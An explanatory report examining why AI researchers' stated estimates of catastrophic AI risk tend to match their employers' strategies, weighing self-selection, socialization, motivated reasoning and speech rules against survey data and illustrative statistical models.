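# Why AI researchers' stated views on risk tend to match their employers' strategies

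## The pattern and the explanations offered for it

Researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Some expect that machines far more capable than humans would, by default, kill everyone. Others see a serious danger that good engineering can probably contain, and still others expect little harm beyond the kinds AI already causes. Researchers often state their view as a single percentage, half-jokingly called P(doom), which is the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad.

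Staff at companies that build the most capable models tend to describe AI as a risk that careful development can reduce, while staff at nonprofits that campaign for a halt tend to say that only a halt can reduce it. Surveys measure this tendency roughly at best, but few people who follow the debate would deny it.

The pattern is puzzling because the people are so alike. Xander Davies leads a red team (a group that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses) at the British government's AI Security Institute, and he went there after Harvard instead of taking a tech job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Someone with his training could as easily have taken a job testing models at the company that made them. There is no way to know whether Davies would describe the danger in the same way if he had.

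Common training does not produce agreement about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed only people with graduate coursework in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience in it, and they still disagreed a lot. One aim of the survey was to find out how well respondents knew the theoretical literature on AI safety. Some of the disagreement may come from their not having read the same papers.

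### Three kinds of employer

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a company worried about AI should still build it, because the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level and safety researchers need such systems to work on. This strategy makes sense only if safety work has a fair chance of keeping up with the models, and if the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier than without one.

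The most relevant nonprofits are those like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is funded by donations and spent about two decades working mainly on alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. MIRI now describes extinction as the default outcome and holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves alignment. In May 2026 it made its claim conditional, saying that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, 2026). The condition matters when comparing percentages, because the chance of catastrophe if someone builds such a system may be far higher than the overall chance. Two researchers who quote different figures may therefore be answering different questions.

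AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The British one, the AI Security Institute, says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, so governments must provide publicly accountable evaluations. Its American counterpart, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government and says it concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Both strategies assume that outside testers can measure the dangers that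 matter early enough for someone to act on the results.

In this report, *house view* means the account of AI risk, and of what should be done about it, that an organization's strategy assumes. It need not be written down. It can be inferred by asking what would have to be true for the strategy to make sense, and the answer is often not a number. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic treated three scenarios as possible, ranging from one in which existing safety techniques are largely sufficient to one in which safety is essentially unsolvable, and promised to sound the alarm if the evidence pointed to the worst. An employee who puts the risk at 10%, or even 25%, can therefore agree with the house view, while one who thinks the company should stop training models now does not.

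Ordinary talk about "what lab researchers think" often doesn't separate what they say from what they believe, so this report uses two further terms. A *stated view* is what a person says about risk to a given audience, and a *held belief* is what they privately believe, whether or not they say it.

Researchers' public statements can differ from their private views, and the match with their employers' positions is far from perfect. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described arguments inside both companies. By this account, many employees no longer believe that their employers can safely release the strongest internal models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely, which is close to MIRI's position. The sources are a small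 fraction of the staff at two large companies, and people who talk to a reporter aren't a random sample of their colleagues. Still, the report suggests that people at a lab don't all believe the same thing. The sources' anonymity also suggests that some of them would have spoken differently under their own names.

### What goes into a stated view

It helps to split a stated view into parts:

*stated view = belief before joining + change since joining + adjustment for the audience*

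A researcher's held belief is what they believed before joining their employer, plus any change since. The adjustment is whatever they add or leave out when speaking to a journalist, a regulator or their boss.

Suppose a researcher named Ruth works at a frontier lab and tells an interviewer that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, while people with her education typically say 30%. (Ruth and both figures are invented.) Each of five competing explanations could account for the 20-point gap on its own.

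| Explanation | Belief before joining | Change since joining | Adjustment for the audience | What Ruth says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Socialization | 30 | −20 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared evidence | 30 | −20 | 0 | 10 |
| Motivated reasoning | 30 | −20 | 0 | 10 |
| Speech rules | 30 | 0 | −20 | 10 |

Self-selection means that people whose beliefs already fit an organization are more likely to apply, be hired and stay. In that case, Ruth already put the risk at 10% as a student, and the lab didn't change her estimate. Her classmates who put it at 50% didn't apply, or applied and disliked the interviews, or went to work for a nonprofit. This explains why the lab is full of people like Ruth, but not why she holds her view, and her reasons may be excellent.

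If socialization is at work, she arrived with an estimate of 30% and her view changed on the job. Her manager and the people she eats lunch with treat the danger as an engineering problem, and she spends her days working on particular faults in particular models, most of which turn out to be fixable. After two years, without necessarily hearing a new argument, she thinks of 30% as something an outsider would say.

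According to the shared-evidence explanation, a researcher's views match her lab's strategy because someone persuaded her or showed her a result. She has read internal evaluations that outsiders never see and heard the best case for the lab's safety methods from the people who invented them, and she has revised her estimate of the risk as any careful person would. Her colleagues agree with her because they saw the same results.

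Motivated reasoning is reaching a sincere belief partly because one wants it to be true. Ruth owns shares in the company, likes her work, and doesn't want to be someone who helps build something with a 30% chance of killing her children. So she looks for flaws in worrying papers but lets reassuring ones pass, and comes to believe sincerely that the chance is 10%.

A speech rule is a contract term, policy or enforced expectation that limits what staff may say without changing what they believe. Under such a rule, Ruth still believes 30% but says 10% because giving her real figure would harm her in some way. A US executive order of September 2026 is an unusually clear example, since officials can comply without changing their minds about anything. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in reports, in letters and on websites. Business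 Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order at length.

Socialization, shared evidence and motivated reasoning have identical rows in the table. They differ only in what caused Ruth's belief to change, so we could not tell them apart even with a perfect record of what she privately believed on her first day and what she believes now. Separating them takes other kinds of test, such as watching what happens to a belief when the money or the information changes. Several explanations may also be true of her at once. She might have started the job believing 18%, drifted to 13% and rounded down to 10% for the interviewer.

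The sum is simplified in three ways. Percentage-point changes do not add properly, since someone who joins with an estimate of 5% cannot come down by 20 points. A more accurate calculation would use log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where the move from 30% to 10% is a drop of about 1.35. Self-selection also affects the second column, because people whose estimates rise after joining may quit, and those who stay will then show more downward change than the full group who joined. Finally, someone who gives a cautious version of their view to suit an audience may come to believe it after years of repeating it.

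A larger simplification is that the sum treats the house view as fixed, when sometimes the organization moves towards the employee. By its own account, MIRI was founded in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky then concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the research turned to that problem. In a small organization the house view may be little more than what a few senior people believe, so the two can match without pressure on anyone. Something similar may happen at a big lab. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote publicly that there was a nonzero chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) puts chief executive Dario Amodei's essay calling for industry-wide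 "pacing" after that post, though the order alone doesn't show that the post led to the essay.

Political leaders can change a government institute's priorities regardless of what its staff think. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and told the new centre to enhance American innovation as well as evaluate it.

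### How much an insider's word is worth

If fifty people at one lab put the risk at roughly 10%, the number of independent opinions among them depends almost entirely on which explanation is right.

If self-selection explains the pattern, the agreement of fifty researchers at one lab may amount to very few independent judgments. Each may have thought the matter through alone, but they were brought together because they had reached the same conclusion, and in a large enough field one could find fifty such people whether the true risk was 1% or 60%. To judge how much their agreement shows, one would need to know how many equally able people the lab's reputation and interviews kept out, and that number is rarely available.

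Socialization makes colleagues' views less informative in a different way, by making their errors similar. If the errors of any two people have correlation *ρ*, a standard statistical formula gives *n* people about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Fifty people are then equivalent to about two independent people if the correlation is 0.5, and to eight or nine if it is 0.1. Nobody has measured *ρ* for opinions about AI risk inside a lab, so these figures only illustrate how quickly correlated errors can reduce the information a group provides.

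Motivated reasoning is worse in one respect, because asking more people doesn't correct for it. Averaging many people's answers reduces errors that point in different directions, but errors that come from a shared wish all point the same way. A listener who could estimate this bias would do better to subtract it from one careful person's answer than to ask more people. Under speech rules, fifty researchers' statements show only what the rules permit and leave out private views, so one unguarded remark from someone not bound by the rules might be more informative than all of them.

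If insiders agree because they have seen the same evidence, an outsider who knows less should move towards their view. This is plausible, because Mills's sources say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. In that report, what the insiders had seen made many of them more worried. But the fifty insiders would still all be reading the same evidence rather than each gathering their own, so their agreement is a check against misreading it, but not against a flaw in the evidence itself.

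### Stakes on every side

People who discuss bias in AI researchers' views on risk usually start with the labs, and suspect that a company with a product to sell gains when its staff call the risk low. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. Anthropic does concede in the essay that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but it is referring to its forecast of rapid progress, not its estimate of danger.

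The suspicion needs some refinement, though. Anthropic presents itself as the responsible developer, and continued to do so after its stock market debut in November 2026. Denying the risk outright would ruin that position. Such a company probably benefits most from the view that the risk is serious enough to call for a careful developer, but not so serious that the developer should stop. Ruth's figure of 10% fits that view fairly well.

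A nonprofit that campaigns for a halt has a financial interest in the opposite view, that the risk is high. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) put its spending for the year at about $7.1 million and sought another $6 million to support a communications team of roughly seven people and a governance team working out how to halt the development of superintelligence. If its staff came to think the risk was 1%, donors would have little reason to fund this work. MIRI says its bestselling book on the danger will bring it no net income, which answers the charge that it warns of danger to profit from the book, but it still depends on donors.

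The institutes have incentives both to stress risk and to play it down. Alarm can increase their funding. In October 2026, as worry about AI incidents rose, the British government announced a further £120 million for its institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute can test models before release only through voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, which gives it some reason to avoid offending them.

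"Strategy" therefore covers any course of action that a stated level of risk, high or low, can serve. It also means that pointing to someone's stake proves very little by itself. One can dismiss the lab researcher's 10% estimate by citing the company's revenue, and the campaigner's 90% by citing the nonprofit's donors. Because this argument fits every possible answer equally well, it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

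## How far stated views differ by employer

There is little data on how AI researchers' views differ between organizations, though people who argue about bias at AI labs usually assume that they do. Most surveys ask researchers whether they work at a university or in industry, but not which employer they work for. This puts a safety researcher at Anthropic in the same group as an engineer who builds recommendation systems for an online shop. One small survey from 2021 did ask for the employer's name, but it predates the release of ChatGPT, and one of the organizations in it has since closed.

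### Five organizations in 2021

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Bensinger worked at MIRI. Forty-four people replied, and 27 of them named an employer. The second of the two questions was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. This includes both extinction and futures in which humanity survives but loses most of what it might have had.

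Bensinger published the individual answers in an anonymized spreadsheet. The table gives the answers to the second question, in percent, for everyone who named an employer. The means and the calculations that follow were made for this report from that spreadsheet, and Bensinger did not report them.

| Employer | People | Answers (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 66, 70, 70, 96, 98 | 80 |
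| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) or UC Berkeley | 2 | 15, 63 | 39 |
| Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation | 4 | 6, 35, 50, 50 | 35 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | 10 | 10, 10, 10, 12, 15, 15, 40, 50, 50, 56 | 27 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2, 10, 22, 30, 30, 30 | 21 |

Everyone who named MIRI gave a higher figure than anyone who named another organization, with the lowest MIRI answer at 66% and the highest from elsewhere at 63%. There is little clear pattern among the other four employers. Answers from FHI ranged from 10% to 56%, a far wider spread than the gap between FHI's average and OpenAI's.

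One can put a number on this by asking how much of the total variation in answers lies between employers and how much lies among colleagues:

*share between employers* = Σ *n*ₑ(*m*ₑ − *m*)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

Here *x*ᵢ is one person's answer, *m* is the mean of all 27 answers (37%), *m*ₑ is the mean at employer *e*, and *n*ₑ is the number of people who named that employer. With the probabilities written as fractions, the numerator is 1.19 and the denominator is 1.95, so employer accounts for 61% of the variation. If we drop the five people from MIRI and recompute for the other 22, the numerator falls to 0.08 and the denominator to 0.74, so the share falls to 11%.

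Even 11% overstates how informative employer was. Small groups differ by chance, so employer would explain some of the variation even if it had nothing to do with anyone's views. If we shuffled the employers' names at random among the 22 people, the share explained would average (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of employers and *n* the number of people. That is 3/21, or about 14%, so outside MIRI, knowing where someone worked was no more useful than a random label. The same shuffle among all 27 people would average about 15%, so the 61% is well beyond what chance would normally produce.

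The choice of scale has little effect on these shares. In log-odds, where the step from 2% to 4% is larger than the step from 50% to 52%, they are 55% with MIRI and 9% without. For the survey's first question, about the harm from humanity doing too little technical safety research, they are 58% and 19%. Most of that 19% comes from CHAI's two respondents, one of whom answered 68%.

The survey was too small to establish that the other four organizations agreed with each other. OpenAI's mean was six points below FHI's, but with six people in one group and ten in the other, the margin of error on that gap is about 20 points either way. Even if FHI's researchers were really 20 points more worried than OpenAI's, the survey might well have missed it.

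The figures also call for caution because only 38% of the people Bensinger contacted replied, and naming an employer was optional. Sixteen of those who left it blank gave a single figure for the second question. Their mean was 45%, and six of them answered 60% or more. Some may have worked at MIRI, where 17 people received the survey but only five named it as their employer. If the other twelve held views averaging 30%, the mean for all 17 would be about 45%, not 80%. Bensinger checked whether MIRI staff were more likely to reply than others. They made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of those who named an employer, which isn't a large difference. He also warned that respondents may have shaded their answers because they knew he considered the risk high.

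The six people from OpenAI were not typical of its staff either. Bensinger had asked for people who research long-term AI topics, and five of the six said they had done a lot of technical safety research. He also sent the survey to people who had recently left the company, so the six may include former employees. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation. The survey therefore compares safety researchers at one lab with safety researchers elsewhere, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the engineers who made up the rest of the company.

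Respondents also read the question differently. One person at FHI answered 50% but added that the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. A colleague answered 56% but said a literal reading would lower it to 38%. These changes are large compared with the gaps between employers other than MIRI.

An August 2020 survey of similar people gives some idea of how much MIRI staff affected Bensinger's results. Seventy-five of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance replied, and the mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, with a median of 10%. For Bensinger's second question, the mean was 40% and the median 30%. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the earlier survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. Without MIRI staff, the mean among Bensinger's respondents who named an employer falls to 28%, fairly close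 to the earlier survey's 23%.

But the comparison is imperfect. The 2020 survey left out OpenAI and DeepMind. Its question also covered catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers, though its format may have lowered them. Respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

### Universities and companies

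Much larger surveys compare academia with industry. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median probability they gave for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 5% in both academia and industry.

In a separate question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Here too the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both sectors, and the median for "on balance bad" was 15% in both. Industry researchers were a little more hopeful about the good outcomes, with medians of 30% for "on balance good" and almost 13% for "extremely good", compared with 25% and 10% in academia.

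Other characteristics mattered more than sector. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave 10%, against 5% for North America and Europe. Even the question's wording had a larger effect than the employer. The median was 10% among respondents asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI, but 5% among those asked about a broader event.

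This finding is good evidence against a large gap between academics and industry researchers in general, but weak evidence about frontier labs. If a tenth of the industry respondents worked at such labs (an invented share), their answers could have differed greatly from everyone else's without noticeably changing the industry median. Medians also hide differences among the most worried respondents. The mean answer to the extinction question was 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Two sectors could have the same median even if one had far more of these respondents.

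In the smaller survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, academics and industry professionals gave similar ratings to two statements about AI risk, while AI safety researchers gave much lower ones. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, the mean was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. For the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, the means were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71.

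The table probably covers only about seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, since all the safety researchers' means are multiples of one-seventh and all the industry means are multiples of one-fourteenth. With groups this small, the gap of 0.30 between academia and industry on whether risk is overstated is smaller than its standard error. The gap of 1.70 between safety researchers and academics is too large to attribute to chance, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and people rarely join such a programme unless they already worry about the risk.

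Frontier labs, universities and nonprofits all employ many safety researchers, so "safety researcher" describes a job rather than an employer. If the job predicts a person's view of the risk better than the sector does, a lab's safety team may hold views closer to those of FHI researchers than to those of the lab's own engineers. Bensinger's figures are at least compatible with this. His respondents all worked on long-term AI risk in some form, and outside MIRI their views did not visibly differ by employer.

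People who work on these risks still give higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk polled its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. That median is five times the one Grace and colleagues found for a similar question in 2023. The summit selects for people who take the danger seriously, so the gap is weak evidence that working in the field changes anyone's views.

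### Opinions about companies and policy

An employer's house view is mainly about what should be done, so one would expect it to influence what people think about companies and policy more than the risk estimates they give. Grace and colleagues also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current pace and 38% chose faster, so people who roughly agree on the danger can disagree about whether progress should slow down or speed up.

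The best data by sector comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They had expected answers to differ by sector, because universities, firms and public bodies have different incentives. Answers did differ on one question, with researchers in firms more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. One would expect a company's house view to encourage this sort of opinion, which a person can hold without committing to any particular estimate of the danger.

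The difference largely disappears on policy. O'Donovan and colleagues asked what data companies should be able to use for training their models. Among researchers in academia, 47% chose the strictest option, that companies should train only on text and images whose creators have given explicit permission. In industry 43% chose it, and the difference was not statistically significant. This rule would be expensive for companies that build large models, so the gap should have been wide if employees simply adopted positions that suited their employers. But most people in industry don't work for such companies, and some of them may have nothing to lose from the rule.

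Respondents also answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers in firms named hype more often than those in universities (7% against 4%), and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). Researchers who had absorbed their company's sales pitch would presumably worry less about hype. The answers on environmental damage fit the suspicion better, since almost nobody in firms named it, but only about 2% of university researchers did either.

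Researchers' answers varied more with their beliefs about the technology than with their employers. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who consider human-level general AI inevitable, compared with 10% of those who don't. Only about 3% of the whole sample named existential risk. This is compatible with the median of 5% for extinction in the other survey, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

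In a third survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts whether frontier labs should adopt each of 50 safety practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Of 92 people invited, 51 replied. Lab staff, whose employers would have to carry out the practices, supported them most strongly. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics.

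This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that staff defend their employers' interests. The list combined proposals by others with things the labs were already doing or had announced, so a lab employee who endorsed it was, to some extent, endorsing the company's own plan. The list also fits the house view of a careful developer very well.

The evidence for this difference is weaker than it first appears. The statistical test pooled 2,285 ratings, about 45 from each person, as if each were an independent opinion, so a few enthusiastic people at the labs could have produced much of the result. When Schuett and colleagues compared the sectors on each of the 50 practices separately, they found no significant differences. They had also chosen experts who knew about safety and governance, so the sample probably left out the lab staff who cared least about those subjects.

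*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a similar result. Respondents rated their agreement with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Industry professionals disagreed most, with a mean of 1.86, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers and 2.29 for academics. Most safety researchers said humanity should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. The survey included only about fourteen people from industry, so neither result is strong evidence.

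The evidence only partly supports the expectation that employer matters more for views on policy than for estimates of probability. People in firms seem more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much, but on specific rules and safety practices their views are either close to those of academics or more in favour of caution.

### Why the surveys may understate the pattern

The surveys show smaller differences between employers than one would expect from public debate, where labs and campaigning nonprofits seem far apart. Anonymity may be part of the reason. People adjust their answers to an audience much less in an anonymous questionnaire than in an interview, so the questionnaire comes closer to what they believe. If lab staff soften their views mainly when they speak under their own names, the surveys would miss this. The people who speak publicly for an organization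 are also seldom a random sample of its staff, and outsiders hear far more from a chief executive than from a dissenting engineer.

The way researchers report their results also plays a part. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments added no further safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Some of the experts may have worked for organizations with a commercial or policy interest in the answers. Saeri and colleagues argue that keeping answers anonymous and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of such interests.

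Anonymity protects panel members who fear an employer's reaction, but it doesn't correct a sincere bias that many of them share, and reporting only the aggregate makes such a bias harder to find. The study also used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds and can then revise their own. This is a sensible way to clear up misunderstandings, but it would also tend to shrink any differences between employers before the final count.

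Of these surveys, only Bensinger's allows comparison between named organizations, and it includes just six people from a frontier lab. A better test would be to ask staff at several named labs the same questions anonymously. The questions would cover both how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether their employer should stop training more capable models, since a probability alone doesn't show whether someone agrees with their employer's position.

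## Self-selection: who joins, who is hired and who stays

Staff at two employers could hold very different views of AI risk even if no employee had ever changed their mind. Organizational psychologists' standard account of how this happens comes from Benjamin Schneider, who argued in 1987 that organizations behave as they do mainly because of the people in them, and that these people become more alike over time. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes his theory as a cycle in which people apply to organizations whose members seem to be like them (attraction), organizations hire the applicants who resemble their present staff (selection), and those who fit badly leave sooner than the rest (attrition).

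Schneider was writing about personality, interests and values, which differ from a belief about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Showing that the same filters sort people by their views on risk therefore requires evidence from AI organizations.

### The filters at AI companies

The evidence about who chooses to join AI companies is mostly testimony. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay, suggests that hiring alone could leave an AI company with staff who sincerely underestimate the danger. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied that selective hiring is "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company. He offered this as a guess, and it is hard to check because people who never apply do not appear in the company's records.

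Another commenter said that employees often think keeping their own company in business lowers the risk, because it will use its influence well and take easy precautions that a replacement would skip. Even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% could take a lab job for this reason. Whether people want to join a lab may therefore depend less on how large they think the risk is than on whether they think that lab reduces it. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many different companies believe this about their own employer, and it would be surprising if all of them were right.

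Anthropic tries to select for commitment to its mission. On its careers page, *Join the team*, the company tells applicants to "put the mission first" and calls the mission the final arbiter in its decisions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Two former employees disputed that this question is part of the process, according to Outlook Business. However, anonymous posts on Blind, a forum for employees, suggest that candidates began getting similar questions in 2025.

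If interviewers do ask this question, it probably screens out people who think the danger is negligible, since they would see giving up the company as a waste. Many people who think the danger is overwhelming will not have applied. That would leave people who take the risk seriously but think a careful company should build AI anyway, which is Anthropic's view. But candidates can rehearse an answer once they know the question. A source told Axios that chief executive Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, so he may not think the screening works very well.

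The best-known case of attrition is OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. Only about 16 remained by August, he said. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was also disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving its staff to other teams. A company spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial.

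A few departures can greatly change the average view on a safety team while hardly changing the average across a large company. In an invented example, a lab has 1,000 employees, and 970 of them put the risk at 5%. The other 30 are safety staff, of whom 14 put it at 60% and 16 put it at 20%. If the 14 most worried employees leave, the company's average falls only from 6.0% to 5.2%, while the safety team's falls from 39% to 20%. Survey researchers and journalists tend to ask the safety team, so outsiders would see a steep fall in concern although nobody had become less concerned.

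Nobody has published what the people who left OpenAI and those who stayed believed. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and he said he could not speak to the reasons behind every resignation. The co-founder John Schulman, who is on Goldman's list of departures, went to Anthropic and then left for Thinking Machines, according to *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. A full test would also need the ordinary rate of turnover, since researchers in this field change jobs often. Still, attrition can filter people by their views without anyone being dismissed for them. By leogao's account, most of the worried people who left OpenAI did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy, and the stress of caring a lot was a large part of it.

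### How well the theory does elsewhere

Studies of ordinary employers only partly support the theory. *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) reviews several. The largest, of 12,739 managers at 142 American organizations, found that managers' personality profiles differed from one organization to another, as Schneider predicted. A study of 93 top management teams in banking found that executives who differed more from their colleagues, for instance in age or education, were more likely to leave. But a study of four British organizations found no sign that attrition made managers more alike.

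The evidence is weakest for attraction. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, measured 14 psychological needs in students and showed them videotaped interviews with two companies, one that rewarded individual effort and one that rewarded group effort. Each student received mock job offers from both and had to accept one. The students who chose each company differed on only one of the 14 needs, the need for achievement.

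Billsberry's own study used real applicants, 621 people seeking jobs at nine British utility companies. Their values resembled those of the companies' staff, but no more closely than the values of other people looking for similar work. Applicants seem to have chosen an occupation that suited them and then applied to whichever companies offered it.

This result may tell us little about AI, since water companies are much alike, while a frontier lab and a nonprofit that wants to shut it down are clearly different. However, it fits the 2021 survey, in which views did not visibly differ by employer outside MIRI. At most AI organizations, the sorting may happen mainly when people choose to become safety researchers, engineers or campaigners.

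### Why a manager prefers people who agree

Schneider's theory rests on people's liking for others like themselves. The economist Eric Van den Steen showed that an employer would select for agreement even without that liking. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) starts from the fact that managers have to leave many decisions to their staff. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Van den Steen explains that people prefer colleagues who share their beliefs because such colleagues "will do the right thing".

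The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified case. A manager has to fill a post whose holder will decide whether to release a model or hold it back. The manager believes with probability *p* that release is right, where *p* is more than one half, and the right decision is worth *V* more than the wrong one. A candidate who agrees will release the model, which the manager expects to be worth *pV*. A candidate who disagrees will hold it back, which the manager expects to be worth (1 − *p*)*V*. So to the manager, the value of hiring the person who agrees is

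*pV* − (1 − *p*)*V* = (2*p* − 1)*V*

If the manager is only 55% sure, this comes to a tenth of *V*, and a somewhat abler candidate who disagrees may still get the job. At 95% it is nine-tenths of *V*, and the manager might turn down a far better engineer for one who agrees. The preference also grows with *V*, so it matters a lot when hiring a head of research and hardly at all when hiring someone to run the payroll. A manager who wants only the best outcome will reason this way, even with no taste for flattery or wish to suppress debate.

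The formula doesn't depend on whether the manager is right. Because *p* measures confidence, a manager who is 95% sure of a mistaken strategy will select for it just as strongly. Candidates who care about the outcome make the same calculation when choosing an employer, because they don't want to work where colleagues will keep making what they consider the wrong decision.

Van den Steen concludes from his full model that shared beliefs will be stronger among more important employees, and in firms where staff make important decisions and the manager has strong beliefs. He also finds them stronger in older and more successful firms, and suggests that success may produce a strong culture rather than the other way round. If so, a lab's commercial success is weak evidence that its staff's shared beliefs are correct. Some of the agreement in his model comes from employees changing their beliefs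 after they join, as they learn together under the manager's direction, so it isn't self-selection.

Leaders of AI organizations often think that the fate of humanity may depend on their decisions, so *V* is enormous for anyone near the top. The model therefore predicts close agreement among senior staff at a lab and much less among everyone else. This roughly matches leogao's account of OpenAI. He guesses that the vast majority of employees there don't regard extinction from AGI as a serious possibility, although the heads of the labs talk about it in public. The model also predicts strong sorting at a small nonprofit whose leaders are sure of their position and whose staff nearly all work on its central question. MIRI is such an organization, and its staff's answers did stand out in the 2021 survey.

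### A worked example

Modest differences in who joins can produce large differences between employers. In an invented pool of 1,000 candidates, 60% put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, 30% put it at 20% and 10% put it at 60%. A lab takes in 80%, 40% and 5% of these groups, respectively, and a campaigning nonprofit takes in 1%, 10% and 60%. Each of these rates is the share of the group who apply, get an offer and stay.

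| Estimate of the risk | Candidates | Join the lab | Join the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 480 | 6 |
| 20% | 300 | 120 | 30 |
| 60% | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 605 | 96 |
| Average estimate | 15% | 8% | 44% |

The lab's average is (480 × 5 + 120 × 20 + 5 × 60) / 605, or about 8%, and the same calculation gives about 44% for the nonprofit. The averages differ by 36 points even though nobody has changed their mind.

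The lab's average depends only on the ratios between the rates, so taking in a hundredth as many people from each group would not change it. In this example the lab takes in the least worried candidates at 16 times the rate of the most worried. If attraction, selection and attrition contribute equally to that ratio, each has to favour the least worried over the most worried by only about 2.5 to 1. A recruiter could easily have a preference of that size without noticing it.

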